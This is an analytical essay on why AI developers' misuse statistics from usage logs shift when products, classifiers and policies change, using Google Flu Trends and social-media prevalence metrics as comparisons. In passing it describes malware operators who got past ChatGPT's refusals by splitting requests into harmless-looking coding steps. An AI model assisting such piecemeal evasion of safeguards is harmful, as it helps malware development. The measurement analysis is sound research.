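# Tracking AI misuse from usage logs when the product keeps changing

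## What usage logs record and how product changes alter them

AI developers keep usage logs, which record the requests people send to a model, its responses and details of the accounts involved. Companies such as OpenAI (which runs ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which runs Claude) search these logs for signs of distress among users and for misuse, meaning use that breaks the company's stated policy, such as fraud or malware development. They publish figures from these searches, such as the number of accounts banned in half a year, the number of reports sent to child-protection bodies and the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal intent. Readers compare these figures over time to judge whether the harm is rising or falling.

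The developer has usually changed the product between one date and the next, though. A new model may refuse requests that the old one answered. A new feature attracts people with other purposes, and a new classifier (a model that sorts conversations into categories) marks different conversations as harmful. Any of these can change the figure while people's intentions stay the same. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from search queries, had a similar problem more than a decade ago.

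### From an aim to a published count

Suppose a man wants to defraud pensioners and asks a chatbot for a letter that seems to come from their bank. The model may write the letter, write a harmless version that asks for no account details, or refuse. The developer normally logs the exchange in all three cases. If the model refuses and he tries four more wordings, the log will contain five requests for one intended fraud. He might instead switch to another company's model after the first refusal, in which case the log will contain only one request, though the fraud may still go ahead.

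Automated systems then scan the traffic. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Trained staff review flagged material in context and dismiss it, escalate it or find a violation. OpenAI bans users for serious violations, and they can appeal. If staff see an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. OpenAI also uses milder penalties, including warnings and limits on sharing (*Transparency & content moderation*, 2026), so a count of bans leaves out some confirmed misuse.

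A letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, describes a real case that followed this path. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack. After human review, OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because the reviewers did not see planning that was credible and imminent enough. The same person had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat violators missed and the company found only after the perpetrator's name became public. The case therefore added one ban to the counts but no police referral. OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the same account if it discovered it now. The change in criteria alone could therefore raise the number of referrals.

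Some cases also start with information from outside the company. OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts tied to a China-origin influence operation after a lead from Meta, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that its investigators find misuse partly through intelligence partners and open sources. Usage analysis can also exclude some traffic. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which describes a tool for grouping Claude conversations by topic, notes that the analysis leaves out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

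Developers publish figures from every part of this chain. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also reports an estimated 65% fall in the rate of model responses on self-harm and suicide that did not meet the company's standard. Figures on user messages and figures on model responses can move in opposite directions, since a model may answer better while more people in distress turn to it. On enforcement, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. On reports to outside bodies, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* shows 126,597 reports for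 the same months to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that receives reports of child sexual abuse material. The number of reports does not equal the number of offenders, because OpenAI may file several reports about the same user or the same image, as it explained in its report for the first half of 2025.

Figures from late in the chain also depend on how much the developer invests in the earlier steps. OpenAI's reports to NCMEC rose in 2025. WIRED's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025) quotes a company spokesperson who attributed the rise to more capacity to review and act on reports, more places in the product where users could upload images, and a growing user base. These factors could increase reports even if the average user had become no more likely to offend, though they don't rule out that change.

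### The measured rate

A count of bans can rise simply because the product has more users. Claims about trends are safer when they rest on prevalence, the share of users, conversations or messages that fall in a defined harmful category in a given period. A person or a model decides which items belong in that category, and either can miss harmful items or flag harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful items that the labeller flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

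With those two quantities, the rate that a labeller reports follows by simple accounting. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system that Pinterest runs daily for this purpose, and write the reported rate as

recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate).

The items a labeller marks as harmful include harmful items it catches and harmless items it marks by mistake. When harm is rare, the mistakes can outnumber the correct catches because there are so many harmless items. For example, if one item in a thousand is harmful, and the labeller catches nearly all of the harmful items but wrongly marks one harmless item in a thousand, about half of the items it marks are harmless.

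Epidemiologists use the same expression for medical tests. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) examines a survey of Melbourne blood donors in which 77 of 4,799 samples tested positive for COVID-19 antibodies. The test had also given positive results for 3 of 800 samples taken before the pandemic. At that rate, about 18 of the 77 positives would be errors, even though the test was very good. Statistical methods can correct for a labeller's errors when its error rates are known, but the accuracy of the correction depends on how well those rates have been estimated.

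Labellers err more often on some kinds of traffic than on others, so one recall and one false positive rate for all traffic are not enough. Anthropic found with Clio that its safety classifiers sometimes missed violating content when a user asked for a translation, and that they wrongly flagged some job seekers' résumés and some programming questions about security. In November 2026 OpenAI published test results for a new classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that its main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the mix of uploaded images across those groups changed, the measured rate would change too, even if the amount of abuse stayed constant.

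So the calculation has to run separately for each kind of use, with each result weighted by that kind's share of traffic:

**measured rate = sum over kinds of use of (share of traffic) × [recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)]**

In symbols, with k standing for a kind of use, s for its share, r for recall, f for the false positive rate and p for the true rate:

M = Σₖ sₖ [rₖpₖ + fₖ(1 − pₖ)]

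This is an identity, not a theory of behaviour. It holds for any way of dividing up the traffic, as long as each item belongs to exactly one kind, every term uses the same unit (say, sessions), and the error rates are those that held in the period. The true rate here is the share of logged items that meet the written definition of harm, which is different from the share of people with harmful aims, as the man with five wordings shows. The identity covers only what the labeller marks. Getting from marked cases to bans means multiplying by the share of them that staff review and by the share of reviewed cases that end in a ban, and each of those shares can also change.

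### Four kinds of drift

Social scientists have met this problem in other records that businesses keep for their own purposes. In *Drifting*, a section of *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik quotes his fellow sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan: "if you want to measure change, don't change the measure." Business systems break this rule constantly, in ways Salganik sorts into population drift, behavioural drift and system drift. Labelling drift is a useful fourth category for AI logs.

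Population drift is a change in who uses the product or in the mix of uses. Salganik's example is the 2012 US presidential election, when the proportion of political tweets written by women fluctuated from day to day, so an apparent change in mood on Twitter could have been a change in who was tweeting. In the identity, population drift changes the shares of traffic. When the school year starts and homework questions increase, the measured rate of fraud falls, though the amount of fraud hasn't changed. Newcomers can also change the true rate within a kind of use if they differ from existing users.

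With behavioural drift, the same people use the product differently. During the 2013 Gezi protests in Turkey, protesters largely stopped using the protest's hashtags once everyone knew the topic. Anyone counting hashtags would have concluded that discussion was dying down while the protests intensified. People who misuse AI models have a stronger reason to change their wording. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that Russian-language operators, after ChatGPT blocked their direct requests, asked for step-by-step coding help to assemble malware. Each step can look like ordinary programming, so a labeller that judges messages one at a time will miss more of these requests, and recall will fall. The true rate may also fall if the written definition of misuse does not cover harmless-looking steps.

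System drift is a change in the product itself. For example, Facebook raised the length limit on status updates, which affected any long-run study of them. System drift can affect every term, because a new feature may add a new kind of use to the sum. The true rate is often the first term to change. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, measures to interrupt harmful behaviour in ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), a user who tries to find abusive material now gets a warning, loses the flagged conversation and cannot use ChatGPT for 24 hours. Someone who would have made ten more attempts that day makes none. The share of messages that are harmful drops at once, but the share of weekly users who tried at least once may not, because that user has already been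 counted. Some people who receive the warning may also give up for good, in which case part of the drop reflects a lasting fall in attempts.

Labelling drift is a change in the policy definition or in the labeller that applies it, and it can happen without any change that users would notice. A new definition changes the true rate because it alters what counts as harm, while a new labeller changes recall and the false positive rate. For example, OpenAI estimated that the image classifier it released alongside those warnings would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Recall would barely change and the false positive rate would drop. The number of flagged images would therefore fall by nearly half on the day of the switch, even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

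Anthropic's child-safety figures are harder to interpret. For January to June 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed 613 pieces of content reported to NCMEC and described its method as hash matching. For the next six months, Anthropic (2026) listed 5,005 pieces and added detection classifiers to the description. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic gave a figure of 15,079, but labeled it as reports instead of pieces of content. Both changes are series breaks, dates at which the figures before and after stop being directly comparable. The new classifiers probably don't account for most of the rise, because Anthropic attributed 12,614 of the 2026 reports to hash matching and only 2,018 to the classifier for previously unknown images. More users, more image uploads, wider scanning and more abuse could each have contributed, but the published totals don't show how much each did.

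### A rise in which nobody behaves differently

A single launch can set off several kinds of drift together, but population drift is enough to mislead. Take a hypothetical developer with two products, a chatbot and a coding agent, which is a program that carries out long programming tasks with little supervision. Of every 10,000 chat sessions, 10 are harmful. Of every 10,000 agent sessions, 40 are. At first agents make up 10% of sessions, and the overall rate per 10,000 is

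0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 13.

A year later agents have grown to 30% of sessions:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 19.

The overall rate has risen by 46%, although neither product's rate has changed. The developer does handle six more harmful sessions in every 10,000, and its reviewers have more work. But a headline saying that misuse is up by almost half would lead most readers to conclude, wrongly in this example, that users had become worse.

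That calculation assumes a labeller that never errs. A more realistic one changes the size of the rise, again with the true rates fixed at 10 and 40:

| Labeller | Measured rate before, per 10,000 | Measured rate after, per 10,000 | Apparent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 13 | 19 | 46% |
| Recall of 90% in chat and 60% in agents, no false positives | 10.5 | 13.5 | 29% |
| Same recall, with a false positive rate of 0.1% in both | 20.5 | 23.5 | 15% |

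Three developers with the same users and growth could thus publish rises of 46%, 29% and 15%. Splitting the figure by product would reveal the shift in this case, but it would not be enough in every case, because the agent sessions might include different groups, such as hobbyists and professional security testers, whose proportions are also changing.

Even with only two kinds of use, the identity contains seven quantities: two true rates, two recalls, two false positive rates and the split of traffic between the two uses. An outsider who sees only one published rate knows none of them. The developer can read the split from its own logs and estimate the error rates by having experts check a sample. That leaves the two true rates, which can change for two reasons. People may have become more inclined to misuse the model, or a new refusal policy may have changed what the same people type and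 how often they try. The developer therefore needs to know when it can tell these two causes apart.

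## How Google Flu Trends and other platform measures went wrong

Google ran Flu Trends, its search-based estimate of flu in the United States, from 2008 to 2015. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its own flu figures a week or two later, so anyone could check Google's estimates against them. The estimates were badly wrong twice, missing the first wave of a pandemic in spring 2009 and running too high for two years from August 2011.

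### Choosing 45 searches out of 50 million

A network of doctors' practices and clinics reports to the CDC what share of visits are for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. These reports take one to two weeks to compile. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) tried to estimate the same share with a delay of about a day.

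The team, from Google and the CDC, took weekly counts of the 50 million most common US search queries between 2003 and 2008. They divided each count by all the searches made in the same place that week, so that Google's growth would not look like flu. A computer then tested each query separately in nine US regions, regardless of its meaning, for how closely its rises and falls matched the CDC's figures. The team ranked the queries by fit, added them together from the top, and found that the best 45 gave the most accurate estimates for weeks held back from the fitting. All 45 had some connection with flu, but 19 of the next 55 had none, including searches about high school basketball, which is played during flu season.

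The final model has a single input. If P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness and Q is the share of searches that match one of the 45 queries, then

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + error,

where logit(P) is the logarithm of P/(1 − P), which keeps the estimated share between 0 and 1. The team fitted β₀ and β₁ to 1,152 data points, 128 weeks in each of the nine regions. On 42 later weeks that the model had not seen, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

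The formula treats β₀ and β₁ as constants, so it assumes that a given amount of flu will always produce the same share of searches. Ginsberg and colleagues saw that this could fail in a pandemic, when worried but healthy people might search for flu and push the estimate up. They also wrote that the system was not designed to replace traditional surveillance.

### The missed wave of 2009

A new H1N1 virus, known as swine flu, reached the United States in spring 2009, and this time the Flu Trends estimate was far too low. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) compared it with CDC data in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. For each week of the spring wave, they took the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, subtracted the usual level for the season, and added up the differences. The total was 10.3 percentage points in the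 CDC's figures and 0.3 in Flu Trends.

Researchers at Google and the CDC looked for the reason in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). They found that almost half the search volume in the original model came from queries about complications of flu, such as pneumonia and bronchitis. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the official flu rate would have predicted, while searches for "symptoms of flu" kept following the official rate. The outbreak also began in spring, and people may describe an illness differently in warm weather. A new virus and a change in how people searched were enough to make the estimate fail, without any change by Google.

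Google launched a new model with about 160 queries on 24 September 2009. Searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of its volume, up from 8% in the old model. Google also used the new model to recalculate past estimates. At the national level, the revised curve followed the spring wave closely, as expected, since Google had fitted the model partly to that wave. Someone who saw only the revised curve would not have known that the system had missed the start of a pandemic.

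The usual test of accuracy also hid the problem. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so an estimate that was always a tenth of the true figure would still score a perfect 1. Olson and colleagues found that Flu Trends explained 91% of the week-to-week variation in the CDC's national figures during the wave that it missed. Cook and colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.29 for roughly the same months, but they had left out two weeks of intense media attention, which probably accounts for at least some of the difference. If two weeks can change a correlation that much, it is weak evidence for or against the accuracy of the estimates.

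### Two years of overestimates

The new model did well at first, then began to overestimate flu levels. Lazer, Kennedy, King and Vespignani (2014) found in *The Parable of Google Flu* that its estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks they counted between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. In the first week of 2012, the model estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 2.86% of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 1.74%.

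The model's estimates were far worse the next winter. In *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), a paper on what had gone wrong, Google's engineers published the weekly figures alongside what the same model would have estimated if refitted on data up to 2012.

| Week starting | CDC figure | Flu Trends as published | Flu Trends refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | 6.17% |
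| 30 December 2012 | 4.65% | 8.62% | 6.38% |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 7.62% |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 8.21% |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 7.44% |

Between the first and fourth rows, the CDC's figure fell by a quarter while the Flu Trends estimate rose by a third. For anyone interested in trends, this difference in direction is more worrying than the gap in the week of 13 January, which made the news. Refitting would have lowered the estimates without correcting their direction. Olson and colleagues found that Flu Trends' estimate of the epidemic's intensity over the whole season was 268% of the official measure.

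### Search features or news coverage

Lazer and colleagues put part of the blame on overfitting, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in past data that will not recur. With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points, some queries will fit by chance, and others will fit because they also peak in winter. The researchers called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". This explains the 2009 failure well, since a winter detector would miss a spring outbreak. Overfitting less clearly explains why a later model overestimated flu for two years.

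"The Parable of Google Flu" names "algorithm dynamics" as a likely cause of the errors in those years, meaning changes that engineers make to a service and changes in how people use it. Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone. Two earlier changes seemed especially relevant. In June 2011 Google announced that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, so someone who looked up flu might be prompted to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it announced that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" would return possible diagnoses, which might lead people to look up how flu differs from a cold. Either feature could increase the number of flu searches per sick person, which would cause the model to overestimate how many people were sick.

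The evidence that Google's new search features caused the errors is indirect. Lazer and colleagues used Google Correlate, a public tool that finds searches whose frequency follows a given series, to compare the searches that matched the Flu Trends estimates with those that matched the CDC's figures. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the errors. They also showed that one week's error predicted the next week's, and that the size of the errors varied with the season. They did not show that the new features caused the extra searches, since they had no group of users without the features to compare, and Google had never published the list of queries in its model. The timing only partly supports their explanation. The June 2011 change came shortly before the long run of overestimates, but Google announced the February 2012 feature when the estimate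 was already 64% too high. That feature can't explain the January error unless Google had introduced it well before announcing it.

Copeland and colleagues at Google argued instead that heavy news coverage in the winter of 2012–13 had led worried people to search for flu. Flu Trends had a filter for spikes in searches, but the engineers had designed it for news stories that hold attention for three to seven days, and this surge lasted all season. They had seen the effect on a small scale in 2008, when the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries as an example and searches for it rose at once.

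*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) replied that the estimate had already been about 65% too high a year earlier, before the heavy coverage. People tended to overlook that error because there was less flu that winter, so the gap in percentage points was smaller. The paper also noted that the 2009 model had performed relatively well during two earlier media panics, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This second argument is weaker because Google had fitted the model to data that included the bird flu panic and the first months of swine flu, so it would be expected to perform well there. The autumn of 2009 is a better test because those weeks came after the fitting, and the model did not overestimate the national epidemic then either.

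News coverage therefore probably doesn't account for the whole two years, though it may have caused much of the extreme error in January 2013. Both explanations could be true, since a worried reader might look up flu after a news story and then follow a suggestion to search for treatments, adding two searches without being ill. Google could have investigated further with its logs, but the critics could not. They found that a file of past estimates labelled as coming from the 2009 model actually came from the 2008 model, which they could confirm only because the Internet Archive had kept an old copy of the website.

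### Correcting the estimate with official data

Google could have corrected Flu Trends' estimates without knowing why they were wrong. A simple projection from CDC figures that were at least two weeks old was more accurate than Flu Trends, and Lazer and colleagues got better results still by combining the two. Their combined model also corrected for Flu Trends' recent errors, so if the estimates had been too high for the past few weeks, it lowered the next one. Google redesigned the system in 2013 to reduce the effect of news coverage, and Lazer and colleagues then repeated the comparison in their follow-up. The table gives the average size of the error in percentage points of doctor visits.

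| | Flu Trends alone | Older CDC data alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 redesign | 0.486 | 0.311 | 0.232 |
| First 30 weeks after it | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.085 |

The redesign helped, but the new version still overestimated flu levels in 23 of 31 weeks and overshot the season's peak by about 30%. With only 30 weeks of national data, the differences in the second row could be due to chance. When Lazer and colleagues pooled data from ten US regions, the combined model's advantage was statistically significant.

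Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) took this further in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, with a model that is recalibrated every week. It starts with 100 search terms and the CDC's past figures, and each week it recalculates how much weight to give each of these, using only the previous two years of data. Most terms get no weight, and on average 14 remain. If a term stops following flu because people search differently, its weight shrinks as new official figures arrive.

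Yang and colleagues compared both models with a simple forecast that assumes this week's flu level will equal last week's. In the 2012–13 season, Flu Trends' error was 4.5 times as large as that forecast's, while ARGO's was about 0.7 times as large. The surge in searches that winter affected ARGO too, but it missed the peak by one week, compared with about four for Flu Trends. The researchers acknowledged that an abrupt change to the search engine, or to how it displays health information, would still make ARGO less accurate. They expected it to recover quickly, which it could do only because the CDC kept publishing new figures.

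Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, thought the critics had been too harsh. Earlier studies had compared Flu Trends with the CDC's final figures, but some clinics report late and the CDC revises its numbers for weeks, so officials making decisions at the time had only an incomplete first release. Flu Trends was still less accurate than that release. Excluding 2012–13, its average squared error was 2.5 times as large. Kandula and Shaman then corrected each estimate using the official and search-based figures from the preceding weeks. This cut the squared error by 44% in the four ordinary seasons and from 5.75 to 0.62 in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were on average more accurate than the CDC's first release, and they were available about a week sooner.

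They concluded that Google could have avoided the extreme failures, and that search data remained useful alongside official surveillance. The critics had reached a similar view in 2014. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, which tested another constantly updated model, found that adding search data to past flu figures improved the estimates. The improvement ranged from 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much history the model used.

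Recalibration corrects the estimate whatever caused the error, so it reveals little about the cause. That may not matter to health officials who want to know how much flu there is this week, but an AI developer needs to know the cause to tell whether a new feature or a change in users' intentions has raised its misuse rate.

### A break on a known date

Outsiders can sometimes measure the effect of a product change directly, if it happens all at once and they know the date. Malik and Pfeffer (2016) measured the effect of Facebook's "People You May Know", a feature that suggests friends, in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*. Facebook introduced the feature on 26 March 2008, in the middle of a period for which other researchers had collected data on friendships among users in New Orleans.

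Their method, called regression discontinuity, fits one trend to the days before the change and another to the days after, then measures the gap between them on the day itself. In its simplest form,

Y = a + bt + cD + dtD + error,

where Y is the daily count, t is the number of days since the change, and D is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The jump is c, while d allows the slope to change as well. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the new feature, and that nothing else happened on the same day to move the count.

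Before the change, users in the data formed an average of 314 new friendships a day. Malik and Pfeffer estimated an increase of 319 a day when they gave most weight to the days closest to the change, and 201 when they used a much wider window. They summarised this as nearly a doubling, but their estimates range from about 64% to 102%. New ties also completed more triangles, or groups of three mutual friends, with the average per tie rising from about 6 to almost 10. An earlier study of the same data, which they cite, found that about 60% of the additional ties were between people who could have connected more than six months before. Many of these people may already have known each other, in which case the feature mainly added old relationships to the data.

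Malik and Pfeffer checked the triangle analysis by repeating it with each of the other days as the supposed date of the change. A break appeared only on seven consecutive days around the true date. The method was less reliable for the daily count of friendships, where some choices of window performed poorly in the checks. Still, a large jump in both the number and the type of ties on a known launch date is much stronger evidence of a product change's effect than the critics had for Google's search suggestions. A similar jump in flu searches would have been hard to see because Google announced the suggestions in June, when there is little flu.

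In the study's second case, the average rating that Netflix users gave to films rose by about 0.12 points on a 1-to-5 scale around 12 March 2004. Malik and Pfeffer found no public record of a change on that date, and Netflix did not answer their questions. The computer scientist Yehuda Koren had noticed the jump earlier, while working on a competition to predict the ratings. People who had been rating films before the jump also gave higher ratings after it, so he ruled out population drift, in this case an influx of generous newcomers, as the main cause. He suspected that Netflix had reworded the labels on its rating scale, for example from "superb movie" to "loved it", but the logs could not show which change was responsible, and no one has confirmed his suspicion.

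### Why misuse is harder to track than flu

Every successful repair of Flu Trends used the CDC's figures, which arrived each week and did not depend on Google's product. AI developers have no equivalent for misuse. No agency publishes a weekly count of people who try to commit fraud with a chatbot, and existing outside measures cover only parts of the problem. If a developer's measured misuse rate doubles after a launch, the developer has no official figure to check whether the rise was real.

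Developers have an advantage over Google because a conversation usually reveals more about a person's purpose than a search for "fever" does. Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues (2021), in *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*, point out that search data don't show what searchers experienced, so they had to link searches to survey answers to find out who had been ill. A reviewer who reads a request for a fake bank letter that will convince pensioners can tell what it is for without a survey.

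This advantage shrinks when people hide their purpose, which flu patients had no reason to do. Lazer and colleagues warned about "red team" dynamics, in which the people being observed manipulate the data for their own ends, but they saw no sign of this in Flu Trends. People who misuse AI models do change their wording to avoid being caught, as the Russian-language malware developers did with ChatGPT. The measured rate of misuse can then fall just as it would if they had stopped.

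## Choosing what to count

An AI developer has no official figure to check against, so it has to rely on its own counts, and these can move in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people each want a fraudulent letter and will try up to four wordings to get it. Under a lenient policy, the model answers all of them at the first attempt, so a week's log contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmful answers. The developer then tightens its refusals. The model now answers 20 people at the first attempt and refuses the other 80, who each send three more wordings. The last wording works for 10 of them. A week's log now contains 340 harmful requests and 30 harmful answers, still from 100 people. If the developer ends each week by banning every account with at least three refusals, its weekly bans rise from 0 to 80.

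Fraud attempts have more than tripled, the number of would-be fraudsters has not changed, and harmful answers have fallen by 70%. All three statements are true, but each on its own suggests a different trend in misuse.

### Five quantities

A developer could track any of the five quantities below. The last three columns show how each count usually moves after a common change.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Refusals tighten | A feature is added | Review staff grow |
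|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | How much harmful demand reaches the model? | Up while people reword, down if they give up | Up if it suits a new kind of misuse | No direct effect |
| People making them | How many users try? | Little change at first, down if they leave | Up if it attracts new offenders | No direct effect, down later if bans keep people out |
| Harmful answers given | How often does the model help? | Down | Up if the safeguards do not cover it | No direct effect, down later if bans keep people out |
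| Accounts banned | How much does the developer enforce its rules? | Up if refusals trigger reviews, down if people leave | Up once detection covers it | Up |
| Reports sent to authorities | How many cases does the developer pass on? | Little change if an upload alone requires a report | Up, especially if it accepts images | Up |

A share can fall while the count rises, for instance if a new feature attracts mostly harmless users. Hiring reviewers leaves the first three quantities unchanged only if the developer estimates them from a sample of all traffic. If the developer instead counts the cases that staff have confirmed, all five quantities rise as it hires more reviewers.

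Counting people means that someone who rewords the same request several times is counted only once, so this is the steadiest of the five measures when refusals change. But logs identify accounts, and one person can have several, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. A banned user who returns under a new name would be counted as a new person.

Reports to authorities depend least on how the model responds. US companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's system for receiving such reports, as NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* explains. An uploaded abuse image can therefore lead to a report even if the model refuses to do anything with it.

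### Views instead of removals

Social media companies faced the same choice earlier, and at first they mostly published counts of what they had removed. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reports more than 83 million videos and 7 billion comments removed since the company's enforcement reports began in 2018. Totals like these rise both when people post more harmful material and when the company gets better at finding it.

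Facebook (2019) argued that content does harm by being seen. It therefore favoured measuring prevalence by exposure, as the share of all views that are of violating content. Reviewers label a sample in which a post with a million views is a million times as likely to appear as a post with one. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 violating posts every year, at first after 500 views each and later after 5. The number of removals stays the same, but exposure falls from 500,000 views to 5,000. Prevalence also covers posts that the company never found or wrongly left up, which a count of removals omits.

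Another popular figure was the proactive rate, the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it. For hate speech on Facebook, this rose from 23.6% to more than 97%. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, pointed out that the proactive rate does not cover what the company misses. Its denominator is removed content, so hate speech that nobody finds cannot lower it. This objection is sound, even though Rosen had a reason to prefer prevalence. He was Facebook's vice president of integrity and was defending the company after a leak of internal documents, and prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 5 views in every 10,000.

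YouTube's violative view rate works in much the same way. In the last quarter of 2020, 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views were of videos that broke its rules, down by more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, a review that Google commissioned, Barnett (2021) called the method "thoroughly sensible". That judgement concerns the statistics, not whether YouTube's rules cover the right content. The rate also excludes spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

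Labelling drift can still shift a series that counts views. YouTube warned that its rate might rise temporarily after any policy update, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a dated list of revisions, records a slight increase after stricter rules on online gambling in early 2025. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024*, Meta attributed a rise in the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook to better training in how to label violations. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, it attributed further rises in several categories largely to reviewer training. Another break in the series is likely soon because Meta plans to use AI tools to measure prevalence (*Integrity Reports, H1 2026*).

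Removal counts are even more sensitive to the company's tools. In the second quarter of 2024, Meta acted on more content from organised hate groups and less content that incited violence, and it attributed both changes to updates to its detection technology.

A low worldwide average could hide a country where people see hate speech every day. Outside experts who assessed Facebook's metrics asked for the prevalence of certain violations in particular parts of the world, according to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019). A worldwide average also gives every view of violating content equal weight, so a mild insult counts as much as a threat of murder.

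A dispute in 2025 concerned whether small absolute changes in prevalence could hide large relative ones. Meta had loosened its moderation in January to allow more speech, and its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes prevalence as largely unchanged for most problem areas. One exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that it rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09%, which is a few hundredths of a percentage point but a relative increase of 29% to 50%.

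SMEX, a digital rights group, argued that the true rise could be much larger because a more relaxed system detects fewer violations. This would be a good objection to a count of removals, but prevalence is estimated from a sample of views that reviewers label whether or not the enforcement system flagged the content. Weaker detection should therefore raise measured prevalence. SMEX's concern is stronger if the relaxed standards include the written rules, because views of newly allowed posts no longer count toward prevalence, however many there are.

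For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of a view is a harmful answer that reaches the user. Counting these answers works fairly well for conversations about suicide, where the person at risk is usually the reader. It works less well for fraud, because the reader of a fake bank letter is the fraudster who asked for it, and the log does not show whether he sent it to nobody or to 10,000 pensioners. Harmful answers still measure the model's contribution better than bans do, but they cannot be used to estimate the number of victims the way views on Facebook can be used to estimate the number of exposures.

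### OpenAI's 79-fold rise

Journalists and legislators can compare reports to NCMEC across years more easily than any other figures on AI misuse. WIRED reported that OpenAI filed 947 in the first half of 2024. OpenAI gives 75,027 for the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. ChatGPT's weekly users grew about fourfold over roughly a year, also according to WIRED, so reports per user rose about 20-fold.

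Pieces of content, meaning the images, videos and other files in the reports, give a much smaller rise. They went from 3,252 to 74,559, about 23-fold in total and sixfold per user. The two counts differ because the average report in 2024 covered 3.4 pieces of content, while in 2025 there was about one piece per report. The full rise therefore splits into three factors:

79 ≈ 4 (users) × 5.7 (pieces per user) × 3.5 (reports per piece).

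The last factor depends on how OpenAI files its reports, and it can change without any change in how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI may have started filing a separate report for each upload. It may also have sent more supplemental reports, which add information about the most serious cases and count towards the total.

Counting pieces of content is also imperfect, because OpenAI counts the same image again when it appears in another account. Repeats are common across the industry. Of the 29.4 million images NCMEC received from companies in 2025, 13.9 million were unique.

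The choice of unit makes little difference for the following year. OpenAI's 126,597 reports for January to June 2026 covered 126,226 pieces of content, and both figures are 69% higher than a year earlier.

That leaves the sixfold rise per user between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI had told WIRED that image uploads, review capacity and user growth were behind the increase. Dividing by the number of users takes care of user growth only if newcomers are as likely to offend as existing users. Even on that assumption, the remainder is the product of three unknown changes: in how many images each user uploads, in what share of those images are abusive, and in what share of the abusive ones OpenAI finds and reports. Many combinations fit, including these invented ones:

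| Images uploaded per user | Share of abusive images found and reported | Share of uploaded images that are abusive | Rise in pieces per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 3 | × 2 | unchanged | × 6 |
| × 1.5 | × 2 | × 2 | × 6 |
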